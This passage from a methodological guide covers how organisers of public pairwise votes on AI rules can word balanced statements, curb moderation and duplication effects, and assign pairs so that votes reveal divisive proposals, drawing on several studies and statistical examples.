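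The random assignment in Brazil allows a cleaner comparison because different people did the same task in different formats. The rankings from ordinary pairs and from screens of five had a correlation of 0.619, so they put about 81% of pairs in the same order. Some of the remaining difference must be chance, given how few people took part. The comparison format therefore seems to matter less than whether people compare statements or approve them. This result is about popularity, and the researchers didn't test whether both formats find the same divisive proposals.

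Recent tests outside politics mostly favor pairs over ratings, but they don't settle much here. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five people judging the beauty of images were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs but gave identical scores to only 5.7% of images. The researchers warn against a strict comparison, since people choosing among three answers will give the same answer more often than people choosing among five. Unanimity is also a good sign only if there is a right answer to agree on, and an organiser looking for division wants a format that preserves real disagreement.

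*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of having language models judge political texts, for example by how negative a campaign advertisement is. Comparing texts in pairs gave better measurements than scoring each text from 1 to 9, because the models gave the same few scores repeatedly. But scoring did better than pairs when the researchers averaged all the scores a model might have given, weighted by their probability. Much of the advantage of pairs therefore came from using only the single score the model gave. The study tested language models, so it doesn't show how members of the public would vote on AI rules.

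### Matching the format to the decision

An organiser should choose the format by what the drafter will do with a divided result:

- If the drafter has to decide whether a rule goes into the text, use agree-or-disagree votes. The drafter needs to know how many people reject the rule, and pairs don't record that.
- If most people probably accept all the statements and the drafter has to decide which come first, use pairs.
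- If the drafter has to decide both and participants will spend more time, use approve-then-rank, and publish the approvals and the rankings separately. Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Surveys*, did something similar with 93 students, who both rated and ranked the same themes.

An organiser who prefers pairwise votes but also needs to know whether people accept the statements can finish with a few agree-or-disagree questions on those most likely to go into the draft. At the pace of the Polis conversations, ten questions would take about a minute and a half.

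## Writing the question and choosing the statements

An organiser who has chosen pairwise voting still has to write the question, choose the first statements and set the rules for accepting new ones. Each of these choices can create a division or hide one.

### A question that both sides can answer

In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to complete a sentence about making AI safe. This wording suits those who worry about AI. Someone who thinks strict rules would delay useful medicines has to present this view as a way to make AI safe. The two statements with the lowest win rates, about letting AI run wild and letting models speak as freely as people, don't complete the sentence grammatically. That may have lost them some votes, though one of the top five statements doesn't complete it either.

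New Jersey asked which effect of AI would be biggest, so its workers voted on forecasts. In 2010, New York asked which of two actions was "a better idea for creating a greener, greater New York City". That is closer to what a drafter needs, but the wording included a goal that voters might not share. A vote on AI rules could ask "Which of these would you rather have?" and offer statements about what companies or governments do. Participants could then choose a strict rule, a mild one or none without first agreeing that AI is dangerous.

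### Statements that people can reasonably reject

**One claim per statement.** The statement that came third in 2023 asked for fact-checking, detection of hate speech, planned violence and live-streamed violence, and refusals to answer harmful questions. Few people object to fact-checking, but a company can only detect planned violence by scanning what its users write. Suppose one group gives scanning a win rate of 70 and another gives it 30, while both give fact-checking 60. If people judge a bundle by the average of its parts, the bundle scores 65 and 45, and a gap of 40 points shrinks to 20. Two separate statements would preserve it:

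- AI models give a source for every factual claim.
- AI companies scan private chats for plans of violence.

A statement can also combine a belief with a rule, as in "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons". Someone might agree that AI models are dangerous but reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. "Companies need a government licence to build the most powerful AI models" contains only the rule. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys about AI, lists double-barrelled questions among the mistakes that make surveys harder to understand and bias their results.

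**Similar length and concreteness.** "Sufficient" regulation came second in 2023, while a statement about people getting too attached to chatbots came near the bottom. But someone who worries about chatbots can vote for regulation, because regulation could cover chatbots too. Broad statements have this advantage over narrow ones, and it may partly explain why the organisers found more concern about governance than about any specific risk. These two are easier to compare:

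- AI companies report serious accidents to the government.
- AI companies don't offer romantic chatbots to anyone under 18.

A longer statement can also include reasons to vote for it. One high-scoring idea in New York was to plug ships into the electricity grid, and its text included the claim that this would save the emissions of 12,000 cars per ship. Salganik and Levy suggested that later statistical models could take phrasing into account, but didn't measure its effect. Until someone does, organisers can limit every statement to about 15 words and leave out the reasons.

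**The pool should include both sides of each dispute.** The 2023 organisers counted 32 statements about governance and only three against heavy-handed rules. Only 96 of the 9,180 possible pairs set one of the 32 against one of the three. If every pair was equally likely to appear, about two thirds of people who cast 40 votes would never have seen such a pair. The statement "Get rid of regulations and disclaimers on just let it run wild" also made the case against regulation poorly. A better version is "AI companies release new models without asking the government", and the pool should also include "A government agency approves every powerful AI model before release".

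Including a statement from only one side of an issue can mislead. In the French vote of 2022, "Increase the retirement age" had a win rate of 57.6 and "Lower retirement age to 60" had 65. Without the second score, the first could look like support for a later retirement. The 57.6 also leaves out everyone who rejected a later retirement. In Brazil, a proposal to expand privatisation scored 41.7 and a proposal against privatisation scored 43.5. An organiser who had included only one of these two could have taken its low score as support for the other.

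**Every statement should be one that a reasonable person could reject.** The wish that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people" scored 64 in 2023. It can lose a pairwise vote only because the other statement seemed more urgent. To find a disagreement, the organiser has to include a drawback, as in "AI models refuse questions about drug doses, even from patients", which a reasonable person could vote for or against. Statements that nobody rejects also use up votes. If they make up 20 of the 100 statements in a pool, more than a third of all pairs contain at least one.

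**Plain, positive wording.** The 2023 statement with the missing "not" shows how easily negative wording can go wrong. A positive statement such as "AI models tell users when they are wrong" avoids that risk. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence for positive wording, though it tested the written principles that guide chatbots, not statements that people vote on. The researchers had a language model use each principle to choose between two answers, then compared its choices with those people had made. Positive principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" answer, had 27% higher odds of matching the human choice than negative ones. If negative principles matched 55% of the time, positive ones would match about 61% of the time. But when the researchers trained models on a set of principles, the models followed the negative ones better.

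### How the pool sets the yardstick

Even well-written statements can distort the result if several of them make the same point. Suppose statement X requires labels on AI-made images. It wins 30% of its votes against a strong statement requiring companies to report serious accidents, and 70% against a weak one requiring them to publish their electricity use. If X meets both equally often, its overall win rate is 50%.

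Now participants add four rewordings of the accident rule. X then faces five statements that it beats 30% of the time and one that it beats 70% of the time, so its win rate falls to (5 × 30 + 70) / 6 ≈ 37%, though nobody has changed their mind.

The effect on divisiveness can be just as large. Suppose the voters consist of two equal groups:

| | X against the strong rival | X against the weak rival | X's win rate with two rivals | X's win rate after four rewordings |
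|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Group B | 10 | 90 | 50 | 23 |
| Everyone | 30 | 70 | 50 | 37 |

The gap between the groups has grown from 0 to 27 points. If participants had reworded the electricity rule instead, group B's win rate would have risen to 77, and the gap would again be 27 points, but group B would appear to support labels more. The original gap of 0 was also misleading, because the groups differ by 40 points on each rival and these differences cancel out. An organiser can see this by calculating X's win rate against each rival separately.

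Rewordings also lower the win rate of the idea they repeat. If the accident rule wins 70% of the time against X and 80% against the electricity rule, its win rate is 75%. It should win about half the time against its own rewordings, so adding four of them lowers its win rate to about 58%. A popular idea that participants suggest five times can therefore look less popular than one they suggest once. The win rate is closely related to the Borda count, an old voting rule, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding an exact copy of one option can change which option wins under that rule.

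The organiser can delete near-duplicates before voting. If some get through, the organiser can bundle statements that make the same point, calculate X's win rate against each bundle, and average those rates. In the example, this brings X back to 50 and the gap between the groups to 0.

Near-duplicates can't always be spotted by their wording. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, instead treats two options as near-clones if most voters rank them next to each other. In a pool of 20 statements, an average pair is adjacent in 10% of people's rankings, so a pair that is adjacent in 60% is worth checking. Delemazure found that near-clones were common in some of his data, which came from Scottish local elections, small citizens' juries and figure-skating judges.

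The organiser should still read each pair before deleting a statement. In the earlier example of two opposing camps, the yearly report is in the middle of everyone's list, so everyone ranks it next to the statement on approval before release. The two are perfect clones by Delemazure's definition, even though approval divides the camps and the report does not.

### Removing one proposal at a time

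Navarrete and colleagues tested how much their French and Brazilian rankings depended on single proposals. They removed each proposal in turn, recalculated the ranking of all the others, and compared it with the original order. They counted a change only when a proposal moved by more than four places.

| Share of the ranking that held | France (120 proposals) | Brazil (67 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
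| Popularity (win rate) | 87.7% | 90.2% |
| Divisiveness | 33.9% | 60.9% |

On average, removing a single French proposal moved about two thirds of the others by more than four places in the divisiveness ranking. The top proposal was the same in both rankings.

The researchers conclude only that divisiveness "may be less robust" than popularity, and say that more research is needed to establish this. They averaged the popularity ranking over 30 random halves of the data but calculated the divisiveness ranking once, which could make popularity look steadier. Places in a ranking can also exaggerate small differences. Nine French proposals in the middle of the popularity ranking had win rates between 49.5 and 50.3, so a shift of less than one point could move a proposal several places, and the researchers found most of the changes in the middle of the rankings. Four places is also a larger share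 of a list of 67 than of a list of 120, so the test was less strict for the Brazilian rankings.

A divisiveness rank alone is a weak basis for a drafting decision. An organiser can repeat the test on the new data, leaving out one statement at a time, and report as divisive only the statements that stay near the top whichever other one is left out. Publishing them as a group, without exact ranks, would avoid implying more precision than the data have.

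### Who writes the statements

The first source of statements is usually the organiser's own experts, who know the policy options but tend to write within their own categories. For example, the 2023 organisers' plan for seed statements had no obvious place for the view that AI needs fewer rules.

People tend to accept a fixed list of answers without complaint. Salganik and Levy describe an older experiment about what people value in a job. When the researchers offered five answers, nearly everybody chose one of them, but when they offered none, nearly 60% of people gave an answer that wasn't among the five.

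Experts may also word a statement so broadly that it hides a dispute. A participant wrote the top idea in New York, "Keep NYC's drinking water clean by banning fracking in NYC's watershed". (Fracking is a way of drilling for oil and gas.) City staff said they would have written "protect the watershed". Hardly anyone would reject that, so votes on it couldn't have revealed a disagreement over fracking.

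Participants' ideas fill some of these gaps. In New York and in a similar vote on education, they scored lower on average than the organisers' ideas but varied more, and included both the highest-scoring idea and some of the lowest-scoring. In the Polis conversations that Gelauff studied, however, only 15.8% of participants submitted a statement, and those statements drew less disagreement than the organisers' opening ones. An organiser looking for division therefore can't count on participants to write the contested statements.

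Leaving the first statements to participants doesn't work well either. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Polis exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for one of Anthropic's language models. In pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and made off-topic proposals. The organisers then wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on principles Anthropic already used.

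They think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since the pool had 275 statements after moderation. That is plausible for votes on Polis, where people judge each statement separately. But the seeds were meant to show participants what to write, and participants had to vote 30 times before adding a statement, so the seeds could also have influenced what participants wrote. In the 2023 pairwise vote, seeds made up two thirds of the pool, so most of the statements that any other statement could be compared with were seeds.

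Balancing the seed statements protects against bias better than limiting their number. For a poll about the 2016 US presidential election, *Democratic summary of public opinions in free-response surveys* (2019) started with six answers typical of Clinton supporters and six typical of Trump supporters. The researchers note that such seeds can widen what people think about but can also bias the result, so they left the seeds out of the analysis once they had identified the groups. An organiser of a pairwise vote can do something similar by recalculating the scores using only pairs in which participants wrote both statements. Organisers can also balance the statements by drawing on party manifestos. The French and Brazilian proposals came from rival candidates, so the pool included both sides of the retirement dispute.

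Language models can write a long list of statements in minutes, but the list may cover a narrow range of views. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) measured how far apart group members' views were before a discussion. The average distance was 18.8 in human groups and about 6.5 in groups of language models. Mixing models from different families raised the models' average only to about 9.5.

*Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by five leading models with essays people wrote for *New York Times* debates. In the human essays, 65.3% of the main arguments appeared only once in a debate, compared with 3.4% in the models' essays. When asked for more variety, a typical model still found only about half of the human arguments, and often missed the narrower ones and those tied to a particular situation. Neither study tested pools of statements for a vote, but an organiser should expect a similar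 gap. For example, a model is likely to miss a night-shift nurse's objection to a scheduling program.

The models used in New Jersey could draw on web searches and white papers, which probably helped. Citizens Foundation writes that workers there "helped set the agenda", but models had drafted the list, so the workers mostly ranked it. Models seem more useful for putting other people's statements into a common form, provided that somebody checks the results.

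### What moderation removes

Moderators have to remove spam and insults, but the same rules can remove a real position, such as the case against all AI in 2023. Huang and colleagues deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a model had no way to report anything. But whether AI companies should report their customers is a question that could split the public. A moderator could have kept it by changing the statement to "AI companies tell the police about users who plan crimes", which gives the duty to someone able to carry it out.

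In 112 of the Polis conversations, organisers rejected 45% of the statements that participants submitted. Gelauff looked at 1,212 rejected statements that had received at least ten votes before they were removed. Agreement with these was 9.3 percentage points lower than with comparable statements, mainly because more people passed. Disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, which could be due to chance.

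That suggests moderators mostly remove statements that people find unclear or uninteresting, not those that make them angry. But the evidence covers only statements that some participants saw. In about half of the conversations, the organiser had to approve each statement before it appeared. Statements rejected at that stage received no votes, so we can't use votes to judge those decisions. Participants don't learn whether the organiser accepted their statement, so they can't object.

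Merging duplicates can bundle claims that people might want to judge separately. When Huang and colleagues turned the public's statements into principles, they combined a request for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with one for information "in an honest manner" to make a request for information "in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner". Nobody is likely to object in this case, but bundling would be a problem if the two statements were contested. Keeping the clearer of the two is safer than merging them.

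Organisers can also lose the divisive statements when they choose which ones to carry forward. Huang and colleagues kept those with the highest agreement across both opinion groups, which made sense for finding principles that everyone could accept. A second vote on only these statements would leave out the ones that had divided the groups. An organiser who wants to find division should therefore save every rejected statement with the reason for rejecting it, and ask people with opposing views to review the list before voting starts.

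### Statements that arrive late

Half the voters never see a statement that a participant adds halfway through. Suppose 1,000 people each cast 40 votes on pairs drawn from a pool of 100 statements. A statement present from the start appears in about 800 votes, which gives its win rate a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If it is added when only 100 people have yet to vote, it appears in about 80 votes, and the margin grows to about 11 points.

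Showing new statements more often, as All Our Ideas does, gets them more votes but can't bring back people who have left. In Gelauff's data, only 8.5% of participants returned for a second session. The largest conversation, run by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen in 2018, received 26% of its responses in the first 24 hours, so a statement added on the second day came too late for about a quarter of the responses.

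Late voters may also hold different views from early ones. The organiser's newsletter might bring in software developers in the first week, and a trade union might send the same number of its members in the second. If a statement would have a win rate of 40 among developers and 60 among union members, it scores 50 when both groups vote on it. If it is added in the second week, it scores 60 and looks more popular than it is. It also looks less divisive, because the developers never saw it. Salganik and Levy warn that their statistical model has the same weakness, since it uses later participants' votes to estimate what early participants would think of a late statement.

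The simplest solution is to collect statements in one round and vote on the final set in another. In the first round, people vote on the seed statements and add their own. The organiser then edits the pool, closes it, and invites everybody to vote on the final version. Editing between rounds also avoids a problem on Polis, where organisers can't correct a statement and have to replace it. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the statements organisers added during voting were near-duplicates of earlier ones by participants, probably because organisers were making such replacements.

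### Cutting a long list

A thorough search for statements can produce far more than people can compare. Kyrychenko and colleagues started with 495 items, which would form 122,265 pairs, and reduced them to 14, which form 91. They wanted principles for training a chatbot, not statements for a public vote, but the steps are similar:

1. They collected items from Anthropic's principles, earlier AI research, the public exercise by Huang and colleagues, and psychological work on values and online comments.
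2. They removed the principles that researchers had derived from the public's statements, and kept only the 20 public statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. This left 185 items.
3. A language model rewrote every item in the same form, beginning "The assistant should", and then turned it into an instruction for choosing between two answers. The researchers checked the results by hand and found that 88.5% needed no changes.
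4. A language model applied each instruction to 1,800 conversations. If two instructions nearly always led to the same choices, the researchers treated one as redundant. They sorted the rest into six themes and kept the 14 that had clear links to other instructions and stayed in the same theme when they repeated the analysis.

A short list can work well for training. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut Anthropic's 58 principles to 15. The model trained on the shorter list did better on two of three safety tests and slightly worse on the third.

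An organiser looking for division could borrow the common format and find redundant statements by the choices they lead to, using pilot voters instead of the language model. But the second step keeps only the most agreed and most disagreed statements, so it would drop those that split the public in half, which are the ones the organiser wants. The last step is also risky, because a statement with few links to the others may be the only one about its subject.

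### A checklist before voting opens

- Can someone who wants no new AI rules answer the question as easily as someone who wants strict ones?
- Does each statement make one claim, in about 15 words or fewer, without giving reasons?
- Do all the statements describe actions at a similar level of detail?
- For every live dispute, does the pool contain a version of each side that its own supporters would accept? Ask some of them.
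- Can you name a reasonable person who would reject each statement? If not, add a cost or take it out.
- Have you removed rewordings, and kept one clear version instead of merging several?
- Did experts, members of the public and people on opposing sides all contribute? If a language model wrote part of the pool, did people check what it had missed?
- Have you saved the rejected statements with reasons, and has someone who disagrees with you read them?
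- Is the pool closed? If not, will you publish the date on which each statement joined and how many votes it received?
- Have you planned to recalculate divisiveness with each statement removed in turn?

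## Deciding which pairs each person sees and how many votes to collect

After closing the pool of statements, the organiser decides which pairs each person sees. Sparse votes are usually enough to rank statements by popularity, but whether they reveal division depends on how often each person votes on the same statement.

### What 40 votes each add up to

Suppose 1,000 people each cast 40 votes on 136 statements, the size of the pool in 2023, and every pair is equally likely to appear.

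- The pool has 9,180 pairs, so the 40,000 votes come to about 4.4 per pair.
- Each vote shows two statements, so the average statement appears 80,000 / 136 ≈ 588 times.
- A particular statement, S, has a 1 in 68 chance of appearing in any one vote. The chance that a person never sees it in 40 votes is (67/68)^40, or about 55%. Another 33% see it once, and 12% see it at least twice.

With 588 appearances, S's win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is good enough for a popularity ranking. But vote-based divisiveness splits people by how they voted on one pair, such as S against T, and compares S's win rate in the other votes of those who chose S and those who chose T. Only four or five people voted on that pair. Each cast 39 other votes, of which only 0.6 on average included S, so the comparison uses just two or three other votes on S. The organiser can average over all 135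 rivals, but many of those comparisons will have nobody on one side.

### Why one vote per person can't show division

Each participant has a personal rate for statement S, which is the chance that they choose it over another statement picked at random. The rate is 100% for someone who ranks S first, 0% for someone who ranks it last, and 50% for someone who ranks it in the middle or votes at random.

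If each person votes on S once, the chance that a randomly recruited participant chooses it is the average of everyone's personal rates. Because participants answer separately, this average alone determines how likely each possible set of results is. Two publics with the same average therefore can't be told apart from these votes, however many people vote. For example, S wins about 50% of its votes if everyone tosses a coin, and also if half the people always choose S and the other half never do.

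A second vote from each person separates them:

| | Two wins for S | One win, one loss | Two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half always choose S, half never do | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The variance of the personal rates, which measures how spread out they are, equals the share of people who choose S twice minus the square of the average rate. For the coin tossers, the variance is 0.25 − 0.5² = 0, so their rates are all the same. For the two camps, it is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25, the largest possible.

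*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a more general result for votes on a single pair. If each person answers once and has to choose, three different publics can all split 50–50: people who answer at random, two firm camps, and people who would rather not choose at all. For any two of these publics, a test that uses only such votes will be wrong at least half the time about one of them. To tell all three apart, an organiser has to ask the same people again, which reveals the firm camps, and let people abstain, which reveals those who would rather not choose.

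They also suggest subtracting how often one person gives two different answers to a repeated pair from how often two different people disagree on it. The remainder is the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people. In the French vote of 2022, Navarrete and colleagues found that participants who ranked the same two proposals again put them in the same order 79.2% of the time. If a pair splits 50–50, two different people disagree half the time. Subtracting the 21% of repeats in which people changed their answer leaves 29 points out of a possible 50. This is only an illustration, because the 79.2% is an average over many pairs, and people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

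### Why more people can't replace more votes per person

Two votes per person show how much personal rates vary but not what the variation looks like. Consider two publics:

- Half the people choose S 75% of the time, and the other half choose it 25% of the time.
- Three quarters of the people choose at random, an eighth always choose S and an eighth never do.

A drafter would treat the two publics differently. In one, everybody leans mildly to one side or the other, so a compromise might work. In the other, most people have no view and two small minorities have firm ones. Both publics have the same average and variance, and they would produce identical results with two or three votes per person. The difference first appears with four votes, when 21% of people in the mild camps choose S exactly twice, compared with 28% in the mostly undecided public.

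*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves that this is a general limit. With two votes per person, some publics are so hard to tell apart that any method will misplace people's rates by an average of more than 12.5 percentage points for at least one of them, however many people take part. With four votes each, the limit falls to about 6 points. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that a standard statistical method comes within a constant factor of this limit when people far outnumber the votes each one casts. An organiser who has two votes per person on S and wants to know what the camps look like should therefore spend money on longer sessions rather than a larger crowd.

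In the vote with 136 statements, about 117 people see S twice or more. If everyone is a coin tosser, about 58 of them will give S one win and one loss, compared with about 44 if there are mild camps. That difference would be convincing if the organiser had picked S in advance. But among 136 statements, chance will usually produce at least one difference almost that large, so the organiser couldn't find S by searching through them all.

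### What can stand in for the second vote

If the organiser knows everyone's party, one vote per person can show that statement S wins 70% of its comparisons among one party's supporters and 30% among the other's. This finds only divisions between the parties. If half of each party's supporters always choose S and half never do, S wins 50% in both parties, and the split within each party stays hidden.

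**A common pair.** The organiser can show one pair to everybody, for example "A government agency approves every powerful AI model before release" against "AI companies release new models without asking the government". The answers divide all 1,000 people into two groups, and the organiser can compare these groups on every other statement. Some people will end up in the wrong group because their answer doesn't match their usual preference. If people contradict themselves as often as the French participants did, this will happen to about 12% of them, and a real gap of 40 points between two groups of equal size will look like a gap of about 31.

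A statistical model can use a person's votes on other statements to estimate how they would have voted on a statement S. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) assumes that each statement has a few hidden features, which for AI rules might include strictness and cost, and that people respond to these features differently. Votes from people who have never seen S can then help estimate how much it divides the public. But if S divides people for a reason that no other statement involves, such as scanning private chats, the model has little evidence for predicting votes on S.

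A divisiveness score for S should measure whether people place S high or low in general. A second vote on S shows this if it compares S with a new statement, while a repeat of the same pair shows only whether people have firm views on that one choice.

### How much data a divisiveness ranking takes

Navarrete and colleagues tested this by drawing smaller and smaller random samples from their French data and comparing the resulting rankings with those from the full data. The divisiveness ranking needed about 300,000 preferences to match its full version as well as the popularity ranking did with 40,000. In a supplementary test, the popularity ranking needed 10,000 preferences for its correlation with the full-data ranking to pass 0.75 (87.5% of pairs of proposals in the same order), and the divisiveness ranking needed 200,000.

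The 300,000 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, which calculated its French divisiveness scores from only 217,034 preferences, and those came from rankings rather than separate votes. But the number of votes per pair matters more than the total, and 200,000 preferences over the 7,140 French pairs is 28 per pair, compared with 4.4 in the vote described above. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of pairs, 136 statements would need about 257,000 votes, or 6,400 people casting 40 each.

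Colley and colleagues ran simulations with 100 artificial voters who each had a complete ranking. They deleted some of the pairwise comparisons at random, recalculated divisiveness and compared the new order with the true one. With more than about ten statements, deleting 10 to 20% of the comparisons was enough to push the correlation below 0.5 (75% of pairs in the right order). The number of statements made a big difference:

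| Statements | Possible pairs | Share needed for a correlation of 0.5 | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | about 20% | 1 or 2 |
| 10 | 45 | about 70% | 32 |
| 18 | 153 | about 90% | 138 |

Taken literally, this would rule out any public vote on 136 statements. Yet the French divisiveness ranking stabilized somewhat, even though each participant compared only about 1 or 2% of the possible pairs. Three things probably explain the difference.

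Colley and colleagues compared incomplete votes with the true ranking from complete ones. Navarrete and colleagues couldn't do this because nobody knows the true French ranking, so they compared a sparse sample with a larger sparse sample that contained it. These samples can agree because they share most of their errors. If the full sample had 217,034 preferences, a sample of 200,000 left out only 8% of them, so a correlation of about 0.75 isn't reassuring.

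In one version of the simulation, each artificial voter's ranking was completely random, so all statements were about equally divisive and small chance differences determined which ranked as more divisive. Colley and colleagues needed more comparisons in this version than in those where voters resembled one another. French voters, by contrast, have real political camps, and some proposals divide them far more than others.

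Finally, the simulations had only 100 voters, while the French vote had more than ten times as many. Having more voters makes up for some of the gaps in each person's votes.

The French figures are therefore probably too optimistic, and the simulations are probably too pessimistic for a public divided into distinct camps. Both tests also measure how correctly every statement is ranked, while a drafter mainly needs to know which ones belong near the top. Even so, both suggest that an organiser who collects only enough votes to rank statements by popularity will have too few to find the divisive ones.

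### How large a gap chance can produce

Comparing known groups takes fewer votes, but with so many statements chance will still create some impressive gaps. Divide the 1,000 people into two equal groups, such as younger and older participants, and suppose they don't differ on anything. Each group votes on S about 294 times. The standard error, or typical chance error, of the gap between their win rates is

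100 × √(0.25/294 + 0.25/294) ≈ 4.1 points.

If young and old people did not really differ on any statement, one chosen in advance would show a gap of more than 8 points only about 5% of the time. Among 136 statements, though, about seven would show a gap that large, and the largest gap would typically be 11 or 12 points. An organiser who published the "five statements that most divide young and old" would then be reporting differences due to chance.

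The calculation treats all 588 votes on S as independent, but some come from the same people. If one person sees S three times and loves it, that is closer to one opinion than to three. The standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + r × (v − 1) × 2/m),

where v is the number of votes per person, m is the number of statements and r measures how alike one person's votes on S are, from 0 (no more alike than two strangers' votes) to 1 (always the same). For the mild camps at 75% and 25%, r is 0.25. The standard error then rises to 4.4 points, and the largest chance gap to about 12. If everybody either always or never chooses S, r is 1 and the largest gap is about 14 or 15. A few people who cast hundreds of votes make the problem worse.

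The organiser can use a computer to estimate how large a gap between younger and older participants could arise by chance. The computer shuffles the labels "younger" and "older" among participants, keeping each person's votes together, and records the largest gap on any statement. It repeats this 1,000 times. A gap in the actual votes deserves attention if it exceeds the largest gap in at least 950 of the shuffles. Shuffling single votes instead of people would separate votes cast by the same person and make the threshold too low.

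### Ways of assigning pairs

The simplest method is to draw every pair at random. It treats all statements equally, and nobody can influence what other people see. It also spreads each person's votes widely. In the vote with 136 statements, the average participant sees about 61 statements, 45 of them only once. This spread helps when comparing known groups, because each statement gets votes from many people, but it makes unknown camps hard to find.

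Salganik and Levy explain that All Our Ideas helps new statements catch up by weighting each pair by 1 / (votes so far + 1), with a cap so that no pair comes up too often. A pair with no votes is five times as likely to appear as a pair with four. Suppose a 136th statement joins when all the other pairs have four votes each. It will appear in about one vote in 14, instead of the one in 68 expected if all pairs were equally likely, and the next person to cast 40 votes will see it almost three times on average. This quickly makes its win rate more precise, though all its votes come from late participants.

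Adaptive methods choose the next pair based on earlier answers, which can save many votes when there is a single order to find. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) cites the well-known result that sorting n items takes on the order of n × log n comparisons. For 136 statements, that is roughly 1,000 comparisons instead of the 9,180 needed to cover every pair. Sorting skips comparisons whose results can be inferred. If A beats B and B beats C, there is no need to ask about A and C. But a divided public doesn't have a single order. If the vote for A over B comes from one camp and the vote for B over C comes from another, the inference that A beats C may not match anyone's view.

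Adaptive methods work better when they look for statements that represent different people. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies this for platforms like Polis. The goal is a short list of statements where each large enough group with a shared view approves of at least one.

In one of their examples, half the people approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. A fair list of two has to include statement 1. But all three have 50% approval, so if nobody votes on more than one of them, they look the same, and a random choice of two leaves out statement 1 a third of the time. As with the coin tossers and the two camps, the difference shows up only when the same person votes on more than one statement.

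If the organiser fixes all the questions in advance, the number of people needed for a guaranteed result can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements, which is impractical. The adaptive method of Halpern and colleagues needs far fewer people. It starts with a provisional list and shows each new participant that list together with some other statements. If many people who dislike everything on the list approve a new statement, the method swaps it in. This takes fewer people because the method only has to test combinations with the current list, rather than every possible combination.

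They tried a refined version on data from 13 Polis conversations, with 20 votes per person. It met their standard for a representative list in 83% of tests. Picking the most approved statements met that standard in only 62%, even with access to everyone's votes.

In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to find eight statements such that as many people as possible approve at least one. On 18 Polis conversations and 100 artificial data sets, showing each person about 20 statements gave 85 to 95% of the score from complete votes. When 10% of the answers were also wrong, this fell to 70 to 80%, and each person had to see about 100 statements to restore the earlier level.

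Both teams had to estimate the missing Polis votes before they could run these tests, and estimated votes may be tidier than real ones. Their methods are also designed to find statements that represent people, not statements that divide them. An organiser of a pairwise vote can still borrow the idea of showing everybody a few of the same statements, since these connect votes that would otherwise have no statements in common.

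Adaptive methods have two further drawbacks. Early voters influence what later ones see, so a camp that arrives first can shape the vote. And Salganik and Levy warn that people may not enjoy answering the pairs with the most statistical value. If each vote yields 20% more information but people cast 30% fewer votes, the organiser ends up with less information overall.

The last option is to give each person a small block of statements and show them every pair within it. Nine statements form 36 pairs, and each statement appears in eight of them. If everyone chose at random in the pairs containing S, less than 1% of people would choose S all eight times or never. If people were split into two firm camps over S, everyone would do one or the other. The software should draw a new random block for each person, because with fixed blocks some statements would never be compared with each other, and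 a statement's win rate would depend on which block it was in.

The drawback of blocks is that fewer people vote on each statement. The table compares random pairs and blocks for 1,000 people, who each cast 40 votes on random pairs or 36 votes in blocks. "Linked votes" are the other votes on S by people who voted on S against T. The last column gives a threshold for the gap between two equal groups. If r is 0.25, at least one statement would exceed this threshold by chance in only one poll out of 20.

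| Design | People voting on each statement | Votes per person on it | Linked votes per pair | Gap to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 statements, random pairs | 447 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 16 points |
| 136 statements, blocks of nine | 66 | 8 | 27 | 26 points |
| 30 statements, random pairs | 937 | 2.8 | 240 | 8 points |
| 30 statements, blocks of nine | 300 | 8 | 580 | 11 points |

Cutting the pool of statements helps more than any method of assigning pairs. Random pairs give almost a hundred times as many linked votes with 30 statements as with 136. Blocks then roughly double the linked votes, but they make comparisons between known groups less precise.

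### A design for 1,000 people and 40 votes each

An organiser who wants to find divisions without knowing in advance who is on which side could do the following:

1. Cut the pool to about 30 statements before voting starts, keeping both sides of every live dispute.
2. Choose three common pairs that each set the two sides of a dispute against each other, and show them to everybody early on. This takes three votes.
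3. Give each person a random block of nine statements and show all 36 pairs in random order. Choose the blocks so that all pairs of statements appear together about equally often.
4. At the end, repeat one of the three common pairs with the statements on opposite sides of the screen. This is the fortieth vote.
5. Store every answer with an anonymous participant number, the time and the position of the statements.

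(If a block happens to contain a common pair, the software can skip it there and add another repeat at the end.)

Each statement then gets eight votes from each of about 300 people, and each pair gets about 83 votes. The three common pairs get 1,000 votes each and about 333 repeats, enough to estimate to within about 4 or 5 percentage points how often people contradict themselves. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, far fewer repeats, at most 64 per question, were enough to recognise lasting disagreement, although the researchers had made the differences between the simulated questions large.

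A "can't decide" button is useful here too, as long as the organiser counts the clicks. All Our Ideas discards any vote made right after such a click, because one participant had used the button to skip pairs until a favourite idea appeared. In a block, the software has already chosen the pairs, so skipping one doesn't change which others the participant sees, and the organiser can keep the next vote.

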